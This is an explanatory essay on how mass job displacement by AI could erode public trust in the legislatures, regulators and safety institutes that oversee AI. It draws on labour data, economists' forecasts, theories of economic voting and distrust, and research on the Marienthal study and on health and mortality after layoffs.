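# How mass job loss from AI could erode public trust in the institutions that oversee AI

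## The overseers of AI, public trust, and job losses so far

Artificial intelligence (AI) can already do much of the routine work of programmers, clerks and customer service staff, and some of its developers expect it to replace workers on a large scale. Economists call it *displacement* when people lose a job against their will because their employer no longer needs the work, whether the cause is a machine, a foreign competitor or a plant closure. Displacement hurts these workers, and it may also erode public trust in the overseers of AI, meaning the legislatures, regulators, government safety institutes and AI company boards that have a say over how companies build and use the technology.

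A loss of public trust could undermine AI safety. Rules against serious harm from AI, such as testing before release, licensing, incident reporting and limits on capability, last only as long as enough voters tolerate them. People who have lost a livelihood to AI and think their government let it happen may have little patience for that government's advice on which systems are dangerous. But they may just as easily demand harsher rules than any regulator has proposed.

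Mass displacement by AI has not happened, so nobody has seen either reaction on a large scale. Researchers have a long record of job losses from factory closures, import competition and industrial robots, but they disagree over how to interpret it. They disagree most over whether losing a job lowers trust by itself or only when the worker holds some institution responsible.

### Who oversees AI, and who could stop a layoff

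No single authority is in charge of AI in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. As of December 2026 the main overseers are these:

| Overseer | Say over AI | Say over layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Can pass binding rules for the whole country | Can legislate. Under its 1988 WARN Act, larger employers must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Commerce Department) | Tests AI models by agreement with their developers and writes voluntary guidance | None |
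| US state legislatures | California and New York have laws under which the largest developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Can legislate. Some states have stricter notice laws than the federal one |
| European Commission's AI Office | Enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots | None |
| European Parliament and Council | Write and amend the AI Act | Can legislate. Under a 1998 directive, employers must consult staff and notify a public authority before collective redundancies |
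| UK AI Security Institute (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology) | Tests models by agreement and has no statutory powers | None |
| UK Parliament | Can pass binding rules. Existing regulators for data, competition and finance apply their own powers to AI | Can legislate. Employers planning 20 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days must consult staff and notify the government |
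| AI companies' boards and safety policies | Decide what to train, test and release | Their own staff only |

The specialist bodies, which know most about AI, have no power over layoffs. Legislatures do, but they have mostly required only that employers warn and consult staff first. The Netherlands comes closest to an exception, since employers there generally need a permit from the state's employee insurance agency before they dismiss people for economic reasons. However, that agency has no say over AI.

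AI laws that address dismissals regulate how firms choose whom to dismiss. The AI Act classifies software that helps make this choice as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. American state bills take a similar approach. The political economist Andrew Hall compiled three years of them for *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) and found that most of the labour-related ones limit the surveillance of workers or the use of AI to hire and fire automatically. As of May 2026, Hall knew of no state or federal bill that addressed displacement on the scale AI executives warn about.

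This makes it hard to predict whom people will blame. A bookkeeper who loses a job to software may well be angry with "the regulator", even though the institute that tested the model had no authority to ask how many bookkeepers it would replace.

### Political trust, social trust and legitimacy

*Political trust* is how citizens feel about the institutions and people that govern them. *Stability and Change in Political Trust*, by Devine and Valgarðsson, uses a definition from earlier work in which the usual objects of this trust are the national legislature, the executive, parties and politicians, and sometimes courts, police and the civil service. *Social trust* is confidence in other people in general. Survey researchers usually measure it by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be careful. *Legitimacy* is the belief that an institution has the right to decide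 even when its decisions hurt. A motorist who thinks the licensing agency is incompetent, and still stops driving when it revokes the licence, has low trust in the agency but accepts its legitimacy.

Long-running surveys measure trust in parliaments and governments. The oldest government AI safety institute was founded only in 2023, and AI companies are not political institutions in the usual sense. So most of what researchers know about job loss and trust concerns government in general, and the data do not show whether it also applies to AI's specialist overseers.

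In the 1960s and 1970s, the political scientist David Easton distinguished between *specific support*, which is approval of what an institution currently delivers, and *diffuse support*, which is a lasting attachment to an institution or political system, largely independent of current results. Specific support can change quickly. If layoffs reduce only specific support, a better labour market or a decent policy response might restore it within a few years. A loss of diffuse support would be much harder to repair and could outlast the layoffs. A single survey cannot distinguish these losses, because a person would give the same low score in either case.

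Low trust is not always a mistake. Devine and Valgarðsson point out that if trust is a judgement of performance, we should want it to vary with how trustworthy institutions are. One reason to doubt the institutions that oversee AI is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own ends. According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and strengthened the technology sector's interest in capturing its regulators. High public confidence in a captured regulator would be worse than low confidence. Someone who doubts that the UK's AI Security Institute will protect jobs is also right, since that is not its task. Surveys measure trust but almost never measure whether the institution deserves it, so a fall in trust may mean that citizens are misjudging their government or that they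 are judging it more accurately.

### Jobs lost so far

Judging by the headline figures, AI has not put large numbers of Americans out of work. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the rate fell that month, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs on balance, because about 178,000 people left the labour force. The labour force has shrunk by a million in a year. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, does reflect their departure, and it slipped to 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). An ageing population and very low immigration also shrink the workforce, and these totals cannot show how much of the decline, if any,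 is due to AI.

The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, a score for how far a language model could take over or speed up the tasks in a job, and measures employment against November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Across all ages, it finds no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employment rose about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth.

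Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in data through July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present this as a measurement of AI's effect. The gap narrows when they account for the education that occupations require, some divergence predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the most popular rival explanation, and it appears in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks but not in those where AI mainly assists them. AI seems a likely contributor, though the size of its effect is unknown.

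The gap has arisen mainly because firms have hired fewer young people, rather than let more of them go. This matters for trust because a graduate who never gets the job has not been displaced in the strict sense, has no former employer to be angry with, and may not know that AI played any part. Research on trust after job loss mostly follows people who had a job and lost it, so it may not apply well if AI continues to affect jobs mainly by reducing hiring.

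People already in exposed jobs seem to be keeping them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen…*, reported in July that Peter McCrory, head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, had found no rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Anthropic's Claude models automate, relative to workers in less exposed jobs. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, although the finding doesn't fit well with a warning from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers is around 3%, and this kind of comparison would detect a doubling, like the one the whole country had in 2007–2009. It could miss an effect well under one percentage point.

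Workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI far exceeds the job losses so far. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of about 25,100 US workers, conducted in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers saw a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. The average was 25% among those who use AI at work and 18% among those who do not. Only the last wave asked everyone this question; earlier waves asked only AI users. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, workers put the chance of losing their job for any reason over the next twelve months at 13%, which compounds to about 24% over two years. However, 53% of the workers who do not use AI put their risk of losing their job to it below 5%.

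Hartley and colleagues then checked the fears against job advertisements and government data on people leaving work, comparing more and less exposed occupations as AI spread. In exposed occupations, advertisements fell a little and moves into unemployment rose a little. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out anything near mass displacement. Fear is instead linked to how much workers use AI. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, ten more hours of AI use a week is associated with a perceived risk 3.2 percentage points higher, and the most fearful users tend to be those who give AI core tasks such as programming. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can replace by watching it do their work, but anxious workers may also use it more in order to keep up. If expecting to lose a job is enough to damage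 trust, the damage could start well before layoffs.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest set of forecasts, from 69 economists, 52 specialists at AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. The median economist expects the participation rate to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 61.0% by 2030 and 58.3% by 2050. In November it was 61.8%, already halfway to the 2030 forecast.

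Those numbers average over very different futures, so the survey also asked about three scenarios. In the "slow" one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant; in the "moderate" one, it can handle almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days; in the "rapid" one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists put the odds of these scenarios at about 39%, 47% and 14%, respectively. In the rapid scenario, they expect participation of about 59% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the long-run fall, some 10 million workers, to AI. Unemployment would be only 6%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey for general readers. That is lower than in the years after the 2008 financial crisis and far below Amodei's range.

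The median forecasts are very uncertain. For labor force participation in 2050 after rapid progress, economists' 80% range runs from 45.5% to 61%, and the low end would mean tens of millions of people out of the workforce. Experts disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. The respondents are a small fraction of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted, and they answered between October 2025 and February 2026. AI has improved a good deal since then, so the 14% estimate is probably the first to have become outdated, and the forecasts for the rapid case deserve more attention than its odds suggest.

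If the economists are right, even severe disruption would show up more as people who stop looking for work than as higher unemployment. This would be harder to see in the monthly figures, and perhaps harder to blame on anyone.

### Three ways to study job loss and trust

A *panel study* questions the same people repeatedly, so researchers can compare a worker's trust before and after a layoff. Devine and Valgarðsson used six panel studies and found that 58% of Swiss respondents moved by no more than one step on a ten-point trust scale over 19 years. Panels are weaker evidence about causes, because other things in a person's life may change around the time they lose their job.

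A *regional comparison* contrasts places that lost many jobs to trade or machines with similar places that lost few. It can capture the reactions of laid-off workers' neighbours and relatives who kept their own jobs, which a study of laid-off workers misses. It cannot show which individuals changed their minds, and people who move away make the results harder to interpret.

In a *survey experiment*, researchers show randomly chosen groups different texts or videos, such as a report of AI layoffs and a neutral story, and compare their answers. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the material. Researchers often give the size of the difference in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical distance of an answer from the average. But reading about a layoff is much milder than going through one, and the effect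 may fade within days.

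## Theories of how job loss could lower trust in AI's overseers

Researchers have suggested several ways job loss could lower trust in institutions, which lead to different expectations about AI. Some depend on workers blaming someone for the layoff, while others would lower trust even if it were nobody's fault.

### Five routes from job loss to distrust

The oldest theory is that people judge a government by results. In the 1960s the political scientist V. O. Key argued that voters reward or punish the party in power for what has happened during its time in office, which they can do without knowing anything about its policies. When the results are economic, political scientists call this *economic voting*. If trust works the same way as votes, a rise in unemployment would lower trust in government whether the cause was AI, a trade war or a banking crisis.

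Causation may run the other way, however. *Update on effects of economy on political attitudes and behavior* (2025) discusses a paper arguing that in surveys people's view of the economy mostly follows from how they vote, and that nearly all the remaining differences between respondents are noise. Alt and Lassen (2013), in *Unemployment Expectations, Information, and Voting*, tested this in Denmark, where unemployment had risen from 1.5% in October 2008 to more than 4%. In a panel of about 6,000 Danes, they told one group the current unemployment rate and another about plans to tighten the public budget, then asked everyone to forecast the rate a year ahead. The information shifted the forecasts, and party loyalty could not explain the shift because the groups were chosen at random. They found no sign that loyalty had distorted the ordinary link between forecasts and votes, though a test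 like this can miss a modest distortion, and concluded that expecting more unemployment does affect how people vote.

They also found that people's sense of their own risk of unemployment affected their votes, even after accounting for their job history and income. So fear of AI, which is already much more widespread than job losses from it, might have political effects by itself.

If people do judge by results, a large rise in unemployment should lower trust among the governing party's supporters as well as its opponents. Votes are an imperfect measure of trust, however. *Local Unemployment and Voting for President* (Park and Reeves, 2020) describes two explanations for the effect of local unemployment on American presidential elections. Voters may punish the party in office, or they may turn to the Democrats, whoever is president, because they think Democrats handle unemployment better.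 In the second case, people may change their vote without having lost any trust in government.

Blame is a more demanding route because a laid-off worker has to conclude that AI took the job, that some institution could have prevented it, and that this institution failed. The political scientists G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten argued in 1993 that voters hold governments to account for the economy more readily where it is clear who is in charge. Alt and Lassen review experiments by James Tilley and Sara Hobolt, who told some people that the government was responsible for the economy and told others how its performance compared. Both messages had modest effects, though the comparison influenced whether people held the government responsible slightly more than the claim of responsibility influenced how they rated the economy.

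Many bodies share responsibility for AI, and few of them have any say over layoffs. On this theory, trust might barely change until a politician or a campaign tells people whom to blame. If they blame an AI company, trust in government might not fall at all. The theory would be wrong if laid-off workers who blame nobody lost as much trust in government as those who blame the government.

A third possibility is that job loss lowers trust through isolation rather than politics. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who had helped study Marienthal, an Austrian village that lost its factory around 1930, later argued that besides paying wages, a job gives the day a structure, brings people into contact with others outside the family and involves them in a common purpose. People who lose all this may withdraw, and then they have fewer chances to learn that strangers are mostly reliable. Social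 trust would probably fall first, and trust in government might follow later or not at all. Young people who never get hired would miss these contacts too. But if replacing lost wages with benefits restored trust while people remained out of work and isolated, the missing contacts could not have been the cause.

Loss of status could also lower trust. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall (2017), two political scientists, linked support for right-wing populist parties to people's feeling that they have low standing in society. AI could lower a worker's standing without a layoff. A translator may keep the same job and salary while AI makes translation cheap and widely available. If status matters, trust should fall among workers like this translator, and it should not fully recover in a displaced worker who finds an equally well-paid but less respected job. If it does fully recover, lost income is the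 better explanation.

Finally, people may resent seeing others grow rich from the change that eliminated their jobs, as Andrew Hall argues in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. In a recession nearly everyone loses something, and Hall thinks the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt the financial elite along with farmers and the unemployed. If AI raises output while it removes jobs, voters would instead be angry about being "shut out of a booming" economy. The closest precedent Hall finds is the Industrial Revolution, when political adjustment took most of a century.

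When layoffs come during a boom, people who judge by results should be more forgiving because growth is strong, while people who resent the winners should be less forgiving. Past elections don't settle which reaction to expect, since jobs and output have usually risen and fallen together. *Processing macroeconomic signals* (2025) also criticises research on economic voting for treating "the economy" as one thing, when growth, unemployment, inflation and share prices can move in different directions. If a given number of layoffs lowered trust no more in a boom than in a slump, that would seriously weaken Hall's argument.

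### How the effect could reach people who keep their jobs

If displaced workers are a small share of the public, a large fall in average trust has to involve other people. *Mecro-Economic Voting* (Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, 2014) suggests how job loss could affect them. In its "mecro" theory (a blend of "micro" and "macro"), voters care about the national economy but learn about it from the economic conditions of people like themselves. An accountant who knows three recently laid-off accountants may think national unemployment is 8% when it is 4%.

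To test the theory, Ansolabehere and colleagues asked survey respondents to state the unemployment rate as a number. Their answers varied with the conditions of people similar to them and correlated with how they voted. In data over time, unemployment in a state was also linked to its residents' views of the national economy and the president. In Denmark, Alt and Lassen similarly found that respondents' forecasts of national unemployment depended partly on unemployment in their own area and occupation.

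This matters for AI because it replaces particular kinds of work, and people tend to know others in the same line of work. Layoffs among programmers could make the economy look terrible to programmers who still have jobs, while electricians notice little. Hall adds that vote swings in recessions are much larger than the number of people directly affected could explain, as the economist George Stigler observed in 1973. Hall expects something similar with AI, as neighbours lose jobs, adult children fail to find a first one, and social media fills with stories about both. But the evidence for mecro-economic voting concerns perceptions and votes, and nobody has shown that it extends to trust in regulators.

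An illustrative calculation, with numbers not taken from any study, shows how much the wider public could matter. Suppose AI displaces 5% of adults, another 30% see people close to them displaced, and another 50% have no such experience but come to believe that AI replaces work. The remaining 15% do not change their minds. Each group's contribution to the change in average trust is its share of the population times the effect on its members, in standard deviations.

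| Group | Share of adults | Change in trust | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced | 5% | −0.10 | −0.005 |
| See people close to them hit | 30% | −0.05 | −0.015 |
| Come to believe that AI replaces work | 50% | −0.10 | −0.050 |
| Everyone else | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| All adults | 100% | | −0.070 |

About 71% of the fall in trust comes from people who changed their beliefs but were not displaced. For displaced workers to contribute as much, each would have to lose a full standard deviation of trust. The total fall is small, less than a fifth of a point on a 0–10 scale with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

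The sum treats the groups as separate, although a displaced worker may also have laid-off friends and firm beliefs about AI. It also leaves out how long each effect lasts. A belief picked up from the news may fade within weeks, while a layoff may affect a person for years. If so, displaced workers would account for more of the lasting loss of trust than the sum suggests. Finally, the sum ignores whom people blame, so it cannot distinguish someone who turns against the legislature from someone who turns against an AI company and wants the legislature to act.

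### Hall's two-point threshold

Hall predicts that such beliefs will turn into a populist backlash once US unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and there is a clear public narrative that AI is to blame. By backlash, Hall means concrete demands for punitive policies, which go well beyond the unease many Americans already feel.

The figure comes from research on presidential elections. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, and Hall notes that Donald Trump would have lost in 2024 with two points less of the vote. Hall expects a rise in unemployment of five or six points, as in the Great Recession, to cause an overwhelming Republican defeat in 2028. Past elections offer no guidance for the levels of unemployment Dario Amodei has warned of. Hall calls the threshold "obviously arbitrary"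 and says "I'm speculating". The estimates come from times when jobs and output mostly moved together, and the link between the economy and the vote has weakened as politics has become more polarised.

The Danish case fits the general scale. Unemployment rose by about three percentage points after 2008, and the government lost the 2011 election. But that government had been in office for ten years, and a financial crisis had caused the rise in unemployment.

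The threshold has two further problems as a guide to trust. First, voters who remove a governing party are using the political system and may have as much faith in it as before, so a lost election shows a fall in specific support but little about diffuse support. Second, the unemployment rate may be the wrong measure. Rainey reported a rate of 4.0% for November 2026, so two more points would bring it only to the 6% that the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect if AI progress is rapid. By then, millions of people could have left the workforce without being counted as unemployed. Still, the prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong, for instance if unemployment rose by three points, most people blamed AI, and no punitive demands followed.

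### Why people who distrust officials may want more rules

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) presents a model in which people who lose faith in government want more government rather than less.

In the model, people grow up either civic or uncivic, and α is the share who are civic. Anyone can start a business, which earns between 0 and 1. Civic owners do no harm, but each uncivic owner does an amount of harm *e* to society, for example by polluting or cheating, and *e* is greater than 1. The public then votes on whether to require official permission to open a business. Officials come from the same population and cannot tell which applicants are civic. Civic officials therefore refuse everyone, while uncivic officials sell permits.

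Civic applicants refuse to pay bribes, and uncivic ones pay only if their business would earn more than the bribe. An official who asks for a bribe *b* collects an amount proportional to *b*(1 − *b*), which is highest at *b* = 1/2. So a harmful business opens only if its owner and the official are both uncivic, which happens with probability (1 − α)², and the business is in the more profitable half.

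Leaving out a tiny bonus that civic owners earn, society's net output without regulation is

A = 1/2 − (1 − α)*e*

and with regulation it is

R = (1 − α)²/2 × (3/4 − *e*).

For example, if *e* = 2 and everyone is uncivic (α = 0), net output is −1.5 without regulation and −0.625 with it. Corrupt regulation does less damage than no regulation because bribes keep out half of the harmful businesses. A complete ban would be better still, with a net output of 0. So people want more control even though they know the officials are corrupt. With *e* = 2, society prefers regulation whenever fewer than about 73% of people are civic.

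The model has two stable outcomes, a trusting society with few rules and a distrustful one with many. With regulation, uncivic people gain by buying and selling permits, so families have a reason to raise uncivic children. Without regulation, the small bonus makes civic behaviour the better choice.

Surveys analyzed by Aghion and colleagues link distrust to more regulation and greater support for government control. Across 57 countries, distrust of other people accounts for about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business, although this relationship disappears when only poor countries are compared. Within countries, people with no confidence in companies scored 0.20 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for government responsibility, and those who distrust other people scored 0.16 higher. The difference for people with no confidence in civil servants was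 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In formerly communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about three percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy to a market one. These are correlations, and the differences on the ten-point scale are small, but they are evidence against the idea that distrust of officials makes people reject government control.

When the model is applied to AI, AI companies take the place of the business owners and lost jobs take the place of pollution. If layoffs convince people that the companies keep the gains and leave others with the losses, more people will want regulation, including those who expect regulators to be no better than the companies. Demand for AI rules would rise while trust in the regulators fell. A poll showing large majorities for regulating AI would then be poor evidence that the public trusts its regulators.

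The argument requires that job loss makes people distrust others, a step that Aghion and colleagues do not supply. In their model, families pass on civic habits slowly, whereas a wave of layoffs could happen quickly. The officials in their model also cannot tell good applicants from bad ones, whereas AI safety institutes exist to make similar distinctions. The public might accept licensing of safe systems if it believed the institutes' tests, but would find a ban more attractive if it didn't. Distrust may therefore raise support for AI regulation in general while making it harder to win support for the more careful kinds. The application to AI would be wrong if people who came to distrust AI companies after losing their jobs wanted fewer rules for those companies.

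### Whether the public would get the rules it wants

The model also assumes that voting produces the best policy for society as a whole. Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, give reasons to doubt this. They expect AI to widen inequality if its gains go to a few people while human labour loses value. High inequality then weakens democracy by increasing elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent. A weaker democracy is less able to tax and redistribute, so inequality grows further. In a summary for the Brookings Institution, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), they add that large-scale displacement could speed up this loop and leave society in a new equilibrium, with much wider income gaps and less say for ordinary citizens.

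They want governments to address both halves of the loop by steering AI towards assisting workers, strengthening unions and ending tax rules that favour machines over employees, and by limiting the political influence of wealthy interests.

Together with *Regulation and Distrust*, the argument suggests that job losses could increase the demand for rules on AI while reducing the supply. Citizens would want more control over the industry just as it became better able to prevent that control, so their distrust would be at least partly accurate. But Bell and Korinek have not measured this effect, and the New Deal does not fit their argument well, since mass unemployment in the 1930s led to more redistribution. Hall's point about the weakened financial elite could explain the difference. Their loop would look much less likely if countries that lost many jobs to AI responded by taxing and redistributing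 more.

### Two predictions for safety measures

People who want more rules on AI may not want the rules that guard against catastrophe. Advocates of safety measures disagree about whether anger over jobs would help their cause.

Optimists expect concern about jobs to bring AI safety advocates new allies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that everyday concerns such as employment can make AI a more prominent political issue, and so create demand for measures that also reduce larger risks. There are early signs of such a coalition. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank had endorsed a shared declaration on AI, alongside safety advocates. It also noted that these allies do not necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites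 a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI. If the poll is right, safety advocates have little public attention to lose by allying with other causes, and may need those causes to gain any.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that concerns about jobs tend to dominate any issue they become part of, because voters readily notice layoffs and care about them, and politicians are practiced at promising to prevent them. Legislators could turn to familiar measures, such as job guarantees or bans on automating certain tasks, and put off testing and incident reporting. In a later essay, *AI & Jobs*, Leicht doubts that job losses would produce agreement on strong regulation. Republicans could instead tell voters that AI is moving work from offices in Democratic cities to construction sites in Republican states.

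Research on climate change gives the pessimists some support. *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (Kahn and Kotchen, 2010) found that when a US state's unemployment rate rose, its residents became less likely to think global warming was happening and less supportive of policies against it. *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions* (2017) found that economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny human-caused climate change. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that many people believe climate policy eliminates jobs, whereas limits on AI might save them.

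An experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, which the University of Zurich reported in 2025, is sometimes cited against Leicht's worry that job loss will distract from AI catastrophe. In the experiment, warnings about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present harms such as job loss. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as a sign that concerns about AI generally do not crowd each other out. However, the experiment tested for distraction in the opposite direction from the one Leicht describes. Leicht's argument is also more about legislators' limited time and attention than about what voters can worry about at once.

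Job loss may affect support for some AI policies more than others. In *Economics and Ideology*, Brunner, Ross and Washington found that good local economic times made Californians less likely to support redistribution in ballot propositions, and had a smaller effect on their votes on non-economic questions. By analogy, layoffs might greatly increase support for taxing AI companies or protecting jobs but only slightly increase support for incident reporting. Hall expects demands for bans on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and much heavier taxes. Hall also doubts that the public would settle for a social contract written by AI companies. Sector bans could slow AI down, which some safety advocates want, but they would not require anyone to test a model before its release.

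## Following workers after a layoff: effects on health

Marie Jahoda's theory that unemployment isolates people grew out of research in Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile factory closed in 1929. A team of young psychologists worked there from November 1931 to May 1932, according to *The Marienthal Study*, by the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria. By then unemployment had affected about three quarters of the families. Many socialists expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel, but the researchers, who came out of the same political world, found very little rebellion. Clavey (2019) argues in *Resiliency or Resignation* that later readers have largely overlooked the researchers' political background.

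### A village without its factory

In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel tried to combine statistics with close knowledge of the people they studied. The team opened a file on each of the 478 families, handed out time sheets, and went through the records of the library, the shops and the clubs. It also ran a clothing drive, a medical service and a dressmaking course, partly to gain people's confidence. Near the end of the stay, someone noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women, so the researchers hid behind a window and counted. They saw 39 of 68 men stop at least three times, compared with 3 of 32 women.

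The time sheets gave the same impression. One unemployed man of 33 listed waking his sons, fetching wood and going to bed, but for one stretch of the morning he wrote only "In the meantime midday comes around." The women still had households to run and kept to a timetable. Jahoda and colleagues thought that a man with unlimited time sees no reason to do anything before lunch that he could do after it.

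People also read less, although they had more time for it. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for loans and added books. Between 1927 and 1930 the Social Democrats' main newspaper lost 60% of its subscribers in the village, despite a special rate for the unemployed. A lighter paper with the same politics lost only 27%, although it cost more than twice as much. Party membership fell by a third from 1927 to 1931, while a cremation society that spared families the cost of a funeral grew by 19%.

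Election results showed almost none of this. Turnout, which was compulsory, stayed between 92% and 94%, and the Social Democrats' share of the vote went from 80% to 79%. Blame did not lead to action either. One father of five told the researchers that the government had caused the misery and so ought to support him, but he did not seem particularly dissatisfied.

The closest measure of social trust is a count of anonymous letters accusing neighbours of working while they drew relief. The number of letters rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and the number of false accusations rose from 3 to 21. This could be a sign of growing suspicion, but officials who had known the village for longer thought the balance of public-spirited and antisocial behaviour had not changed.

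The local doctor said adults became healthier at first because they no longer breathed factory dust and spent more time outdoors. The children had no such benefit, and a third of those under 14 were in poor condition. Among the healthiest children, 38% had a father who still worked, compared with none of the least healthy.

*Marienthal* describes one village and has no comparison village whose factory stayed open, though some of its figures start in 1927, two years before the closure. About 60 people, probably the more energetic ones, had already left, and Lazarsfeld later admitted that the team's sampling had probably never been very good. The study also cannot separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money. Relief was about a quarter of normal wages, and families with higher incomes had better morale. Those the researchers called "unbroken" had 34 schillings a month per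 adult-equivalent, while the "apathetic" had 19. A recent job guarantee in the same town is a better test of the effects of work itself.

### Death rates after mass layoffs

Modern research uses far larger samples. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the earnings records of 21,573 Pennsylvania men to death records up to 2006. Each man had kept the same main employer, with at least 50 staff, from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left his firm between 1980 and 1986 and, the following year, the firm's workforce was at least 30% below its peak. About a third of the men were displaced by this definition.

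In the year after displacement, these men's death rate was 50–100% higher than it would otherwise have been. The excess shrank over time but was still 10–15% twenty years later. If it lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. The absolute risk was small, since the men were mostly in their thirties and forties. From 1987 to 1993, about 5.2 in every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of those who were not displaced.

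Sullivan and von Wachter gave several reasons to doubt that their results arose because firms laid off their sickest workers first. A steel mill does not cut a third of its staff because of one worker's poor health, and many Pennsylvania firms at the time dismissed people by seniority, which left managers little choice. The estimates barely changed after adjustment for each man's earlier earnings, time out of work and industry, or when the comparison was between men at the same firm. Sullivan and von Wachter also excluded men who died in the year of the mass layoff, because a man who died while still employed would otherwise be counted as having lost his job.

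Their most convincing check compares everyone at firms that had a mass layoff, including the men who stayed, with similar men at stable firms. Managers' choice of whom to dismiss cannot affect this comparison, because it includes all the men at the firm, whether healthy or sick. A mass layoff raised a man's chance of losing his job by about 30 percentage points, so they divided the difference in death rates by 0.3 to estimate the effect on the men who lost their jobs. In an invented example, if deaths rose by 4% across the whole workforce and the men who stayed were unharmed, the rise among the displaced would be about 13%. The long-run results of this check were about as large as the main estimates.

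Lost earnings seem to explain much of the long-run harm. The displaced men earned 15–20% less in the long run, and in these data 10% lower earnings went with a death rate about 5% higher. That would account for half to three quarters of the long-run excess in deaths. Sullivan and von Wachter do not treat this as proof of cause, since other effects of a layoff, such as depression, could reduce both a man's earnings and his health. Men who kept their jobs at shrinking firms do not seem to have had higher death rates, which is indirect evidence that fear of a layoff does less damage to health than the layoff itself. So far, AI has caused fear of layoffs more widely than it has caused layoffs.

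The Pennsylvania results are least reliable when applied to other kinds of workers, and especially to graduates who never get a first job. The sample excluded women because too few had held such stable jobs, and the layoffs took place during a severe recession in a steel state. Men displaced near retirement age suffered little long-run harm.

### Mental health, and countries with universal health cover

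Deaths are rare at working age, but distress is common. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, pooled 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. Unemployed people scored about half a standard deviation worse than employed people, and 34% of them had psychological problems, against 16% of the employed. The studies that followed people, together with natural experiments such as factory closures, suggest that unemployment causes the distress. People in poor mental health are also more likely to lose a job and take longer to find one, but Paul and Moser found that this effect was weak.

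Manual workers suffered more from losing their jobs than office workers, whose jobs language models threaten most. The harm was also greater in countries with weak unemployment protection. Programmes that counselled or trained unemployed people reduced distress by about a third of a standard deviation, even among those who did not find work. If distress is what lowers trust, such programmes should restore some trust even among people who remain unemployed.

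Losing health insurance does not fully explain why layoffs raise death rates. Americans often lose their cover with their job, and Sullivan and von Wachter had no data on insurance, but layoffs also raise death rates in the Netherlands, where cover does not depend on an employer. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* uses Dutch official records on older men with steady careers and takes into account how many workers had died at each firm in earlier years. It estimates that a firm's closure raised the chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points, or six extra deaths per 1,000 men, and presents evidence that stress and changes in lifestyle were responsible.

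The harm may also extend to the worker's partner. *In Sickness and in Health*, by Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, matches employment records to death and patient records to study how a man's job loss affects both partners' health. A survey of laid-off workers alone would miss any effect on the other partner.

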